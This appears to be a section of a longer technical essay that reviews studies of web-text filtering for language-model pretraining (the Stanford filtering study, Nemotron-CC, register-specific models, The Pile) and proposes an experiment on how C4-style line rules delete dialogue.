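In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the Stanford researchers Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto asked whether web text needs filtering at all. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl pages collected before 2023, with the text extracted by resiliparse, and made five filtered versions of the sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
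|---|---|---|
| stop words | pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| repetition | pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | pages that a language detector rates as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb-style | pages that pass these three filters and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | what remains after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

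Most comparisons of filters fix the model size and the length of training. Mohri and colleagues instead looked for the best result that each dataset D could give at any cost:

L*(D) = the minimum, over M and N, of ℓ(D, M, N),

where M is the number of parameters, N the number of training steps, and ℓ the loss on separate test text. Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, and many runs went through the same text repeatedly.

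The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do as well with unfiltered text as with any of the first four filtered versions in the table. Given enough training, models with about 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss in this comparison came from a billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample.

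Repetition is probably part of the explanation. The RefinedWeb-style version has only about 87 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens goes through it about 115 times, compared with 15 times for the full sample. After that many passes, a model has little left to learn from the filtered pages, while the discarded ones still contain something new. DCLM-Baseline was even smaller, at about 14 million tokens. To check whether this made the comparison unfair, Mohri and colleagues also tested it with 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb-style version had, and the full sample still gave better results.

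### Why small budgets still favour filtering

A short training run can't use all the available text, so every navigation menu included in it takes the place of a better passage. Filtering only starts to hurt when the run is long enough to use up the filtered text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues expect heavily filtered datasets to become a practical constraint as compute budgets grow. According to Mohri and colleagues, the same paper also found that repeating high-quality text can work better than using less strictly filtered text when compute is limited.

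Model size matters too. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks. If the tasks have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ and the model has room for r of them, its lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²_ρ + noise.

The model learns the strongest tasks and leaves out the rest. If predicting menus is one of the stronger tasks, it takes up capacity that a small model could have used for something else. Once r is at least ρ, the model can learn every task, and the menus do no harm. Language models are far more complicated, but this matches the experiments, in which only the larger models benefited from unfiltered text.

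The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text rises quickly with the amount of text. In models with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb-style version after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Extending this trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake at about 10³⁰ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training). They put the largest known pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, one two-thousandth of that, and cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

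They reached this figure in two ways, once by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once by assuming four passes through the pool. The two estimates agree on compute but give model sizes about tenfold apart. Training takes roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so the first assumption gives about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes, and the second gives about 170 trillion parameters. The target pool is also 24,000 times the size of the largest sample they tested. The direction of the trend is fairly convincing, but the figure is a rough guess.

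For now, then, a corpus builder with an ordinary budget still has good reason to filter.

### From whole pages to single lines

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of line-level rules. The first three filters in the table keep or discard whole pages, and Mohri and colleagues don't say whether their RefinedWeb-style version also edits lines. Unfiltered text restores whole pages of every kind and in every language, so its advantage can't show that the replies that line-level rules remove from an interview were worth keeping.

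Another limit is that none of the three evaluation sets measures conversation well. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on C4, on the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu, and on Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text. C4 has lost most lines that end in curly quotation marks, so if a model became better at predicting such speech, the improvement would barely show in its loss on C4. This doesn't undermine the general result, since training on unfiltered text gave lower loss on each of the three sets, and testing on cleaned text should if anything favour the filtered versions.

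A second set of runs is more relevant to line-level removal because it damaged the text within each page. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the 670-million-token sample. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with this extra text than without it, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. Even then, the model was still improving when training stopped. If a model can learn from pages with no word order, a few missing lines may not harm it much.

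The shuffled pages were added to an intact original sample, though, whereas line removal damages the only copy that the model sees. Mohri and colleagues also suspect that irrelevant text does models little harm, but that text teaching a wrong continuation is harmful, such as a page on which the capital of France is Copenhagen. Keeping a menu adds irrelevant text, while deleting "No." from the exchange about the boat gives the question "Did you see the boat leave?" a continuation that its writer never intended. By this reasoning, deleting a reply could do more harm than keeping a menu, but nobody has tested this.

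### Nemotron-CC: no hand-written filters on the best pages

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested hand-written filters at a more typical scale in *Nemotron-CC*. They were building a web corpus at NVIDIA large enough for training runs of 15 trillion tokens, which needed more good text than existing corpora offered. Their starting pipeline used filters from C4 and Gopher, plus one that removed pages unlike Wikipedia and books.

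The experiment used four models, each with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Web text from 13 crawls made up 73% of the training data. A page counted as "high-quality" if FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored it at least 3 out of 5 for educational value.

| Extractor and filters | All tokens (billions) | High-quality tokens (billions) | MMLU | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
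| trafilatura, all pages filtered | 994 | 80 | 55.4 | 60.6 |
| jusText, all pages filtered | 1,380 | 104 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| jusText, no pages filtered | 1,804 | 127 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| jusText, only lower-quality pages filtered | about 1,403 | 127 | 57.5 | 60.6 |

(The total in the last row is calculated from the rows above it.)

Switching from trafilatura with filters to jusText without them gave 57.4% more high-quality text, and the scores barely changed. Filtering only the lower-quality pages gave the best MMLU score, and NVIDIA used that approach for the corpus.

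Judging by the token counts, the filters were also poor at distinguishing good pages from bad ones. With jusText, they removed 18.1% of the high-quality text and, by subtraction, 23.9% of the rest. This is only a little better than deleting text at random, which would have removed the same share of both. If the classifier measures quality reasonably well, this is a serious argument against the filters.

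The two-point gain on MMLU is weaker evidence that the rescued text itself was valuable. Exempting only the good pages from the filters raised their share of the corpus to about 9%, compared with 7.5% with all the filters on and 7.0% with none. The larger share of educational text could by itself explain the gain on a test like MMLU.

For dialogue, the experiment has the same limitation as the earlier comparisons of C4 and RefinedWeb. Su and colleagues switched all the filters on or off together and don't list the individual rules, so it's unclear whether they included C4's terminal-punctuation rule. The other 27% of the training data was the same for every model and included books and some conversational text, which could have made up for speech missing from the web pages.

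The exemption applies only to pages that the classifier rates highly. A play or a comment thread has little educational value in the usual sense, so in this experiment it would probably have gone through all the filters.

The finished corpus uses different classifiers, which could matter a lot for fiction. DCLM's developers trained one of them partly on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On one crawl, NVIDIA compared the pages this classifier rated highly with those chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and only 10.1% of the pages were on both lists. The DCLM classifier chose 5,499 pages from fanfiction.net, a site for stories by fans, making it one of that classifier's twenty most common sites. The site isn't in the FineWeb-Edu classifier's top twenty. A story full of dialogue could therefore skip the hand-written filters or be checked by all of them,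 depending on which classifier judged it.

### Models trained on one kind of text

Deleting dialogue and comments with line rules matters mainly if they are useful for training a model. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, trained separate models on different registers, or kinds of web text, such as news, discussion and instructions. They used the HPLT corpus, whose pages a classifier had already labelled by register. They chose the version that had been deduplicated but not cleaned further, because cleaning might remove more of some registers than of others.

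Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. The scores are averages over nine multiple-choice tests.

| Training text | Tokens available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| random mixture of all registers | – | 45.7% |
| opinion, such as reviews and opinion blogs | 416 billion | 44.7% |
| narrative, including news and blogs | 545 billion | 44.1% |
| interactive discussion, such as forums | 314 billion | 43.1% |
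| spoken, such as interviews and speeches | 32 billion | 42.2% |
| news only | 404 billion | 41.8% |
| song lyrics and poems | 20 billion | 35.8% |

The discussion model scored 2.6 points below the mixture, and the spoken model 3.5 points below. The news model scored lower than both, so any argument for deleting comments based on these scores would apply slightly more strongly to news articles. The mixture also outscored each main register on its own, which suggests that variety has a value that the separate scores don't measure.

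Myntti and colleagues then combined the more successful registers in equal parts. A mixture of instructions, descriptions, opinion and narrative scored 47.2%. Adding discussion lowered the score to 46.4%, and then also adding spoken text left it almost unchanged, at 46.5%. Both still beat the random mixture. The total amount of training text stayed the same, so each addition reduced the amount of text from the other registers. Myntti and colleagues point out that the drop could come from this reduction or from harmful qualities in the discussions. They trained one model per mixture, so the 0.8-point drop may also be partly due to chance.

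The ranking depends heavily on which tests are used. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations and on working out what a pronoun refers to, but barely beat guessing on the harder science questions. The spoken model did comparatively well on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The lyrics model scored poorly, but Myntti and colleagues note that none of the tests measures poetic ability, which may still be worth having. The tests don't measure conversational ability either, and it may also be worth having.

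These results are about whole pages of discussion or speech, but line rules mostly damage speech inside other pages. A reply in a news report may be useful because it explains the next paragraph, and training on a separate set of interviews can't test for that.

### Subtitles, novels and chat after CCNet

*The Pile* includes the closest thing to a test of how line-level removal affects dialogue. It compares three models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 40 GB of text. One was trained on raw English WET text and another on the English part of CC-100, a corpus built with CCNet. CCNet deletes repeated lines, but it also keeps only pages that a model trained on Wikipedia predicts well, as *CCMatrix* (2019) explains.

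The designers then tested the models on many kinds of text. The scores are in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Test text | Trained on CC-100 | Trained on raw text |
|---|---|---|
| film and television subtitles | 1.183 | 1.214 |
| fiction (BookCorpus2) | 1.135 | 1.091 |
| older books (Project Gutenberg) | 1.278 | 1.224 |
| Hacker News comments | 1.435 | 1.231 |
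| company emails (Enron) | 1.330 | 1.048 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 2.124 | 1.569 |

The model trained on the cleaned corpus predicted subtitles slightly better than the model trained on raw text, even though subtitles are almost pure dialogue and full of the stock phrases that line deduplication deletes. It also did better on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel, with 49.7% correct against 43.8%. The model trained on raw text did better on whole books, comments, emails and chat.

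*The Pile* attributes the large gap on chat logs to the Wikipedia-based filter discarding too many unusual pages. The even larger gap on computer code, 1.651 against 0.930, fits that explanation. Chat logs from a software forum are full of usernames and commands, so their gap may have the same cause as the gap on code, rather than being damage from line removal.

The subtitle result is mild evidence that line deduplication doesn't severely damage a model's ability to handle dialogue. But 40 GB of raw WET text contains a lot of navigation menus, so the model trained on it got far fewer real sentences of any kind. The datasets also came from different pages. CCNet has no end-mark test, so the comparison can't show the effect of C4's treatment of curly quotation marks.

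### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would train models on the same pages with different lines deleted. The builder would extract the text once, apply each rule to a separate copy, and turn off the sentence minimum and the removal gate so that every copy keeps every page. Otherwise, the test couldn't separate the effect of losing lines from the effect of losing whole pages.

Five versions would separate most of the possible causes. The table shows what each would do to the ferry story.

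| Version | Lines deleted | Words left of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| full text | none | 89 |
| only boilerplate deleted | 9 | 87 |
| C4's line rules, three-word minimum | 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 54 |
| the same rules, accepting curly quotation marks | 5, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 64 |
| random lines deleted, matching C4's total | varies | about 54 |

Comparing C4's version with the boilerplate-only version would isolate the effect of removing speech, captions and comments. Comparing C4's version with the full text wouldn't be enough, because C4's rules also delete menus, and the benefit of removing those could hide the harm of removing speech. To make the boilerplate-only version, people would need to label a sample of lines and train a classifier on the labels, ideally one that also uses the neighbouring lines as input. The fourth version would measure the harm from the curly-quotation-mark problem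 alone. The random version would show whether it matters which lines are missing, or only that some are.

The models trained on each version also need to train on the same number of tokens. Suppose the full text has 100 billion tokens and a rule removes 30%, as C4's punctuation rule did in FineWeb's test. If both models train on 100 billion tokens, the one with the shorter text goes through it about 1.4 times. This is probably acceptable, since Myntti and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes did little harm. A second pair of runs could stop at 70 billion tokens so that neither model repeats any text.

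The test text should include novels, interviews, comment threads and ordinary news reports, none of it filtered by a line rule. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) provides much of what this test needs. It measures how well a model predicts 546 kinds of English text and code, including posts from 100 Reddit forums and tweets in African American English. The researchers trained six matched one-billion-parameter models, one each on C4, the English part of mC4, RefinedWeb, *The Pile*, RedPajama and Dolma. Models trained only on Common Crawl predicted some kinds of text poorly, and in some cases more training didn't reliably help. The six corpora differ in much more than their line rules, so these poor results can't be attributed to deleted lines.

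*Paloma* would need some changes for this purpose. Its Reddit posts come from Dolma, which drops comments of fewer than 500 characters, so the test probably has few short replies. Formatting can also affect the results more than anything else does. One model had a perplexity of 391,171 on academic papers from RedPajama and 14 on similar papers from Dolma. Magnusson and colleagues warn that such differences can come from how each collection was prepared. They also found that a small number of very common strings account for most of the measured loss.

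Quotation marks could cause this kind of problem. C4 contains very few lines that end in a curly quotation mark, so a model trained on it would predict that character badly even if it handled the rest of the conversation well. The experiment should therefore report the loss on quotation marks separately from the loss on words, and the loss on the words of a reply separately from the loss on the narration that follows. If deleting replies does harm, the damage should be largest in replies and the narration right after them, and smaller in long stretches of description.

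A simple multiple-choice test could check understanding more directly. The model would see a conversation and choose the real next reply from four options, the other three being replies from elsewhere in the same conversation. Vocabulary and style would then be little help, so the model would have to follow who had asked what.

The builder could keep the answers out of the training data by using *Paloma*'s method, which discards any training page that shares a paragraph with the test text. The method ignores paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens because short strings such as "What do you mean by that?" often match by coincidence.

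The result may depend on model size, so the experiment needs several sizes, including some above the 330 million parameters where unfiltered text began to give better results in the Stanford study. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives a way to compare them. The researchers filtered out tokens from a domain they didn't want models to learn, then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on that domain. The filtered models fell further behind as compute grew. Line rules delete speech much less thoroughly, so the effect on dialogue should be weaker, but the same calculation would work. If a model trained on C4's version had the same loss on dialogue as a full-text model trained with half the compute, the rule would have wasted half the compute for dialogue.

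Myntti and colleagues needed about 10,750 GPU hours for each of their models, so training all five versions twice at that size would take roughly 107,500. The Stanford experiments took a little over 20,000 hours in total, on faster GPUs and with most models at or below a billion parameters. A university group could run a first test at that smaller scale, and could start with just the boilerplate-only version and C4's.
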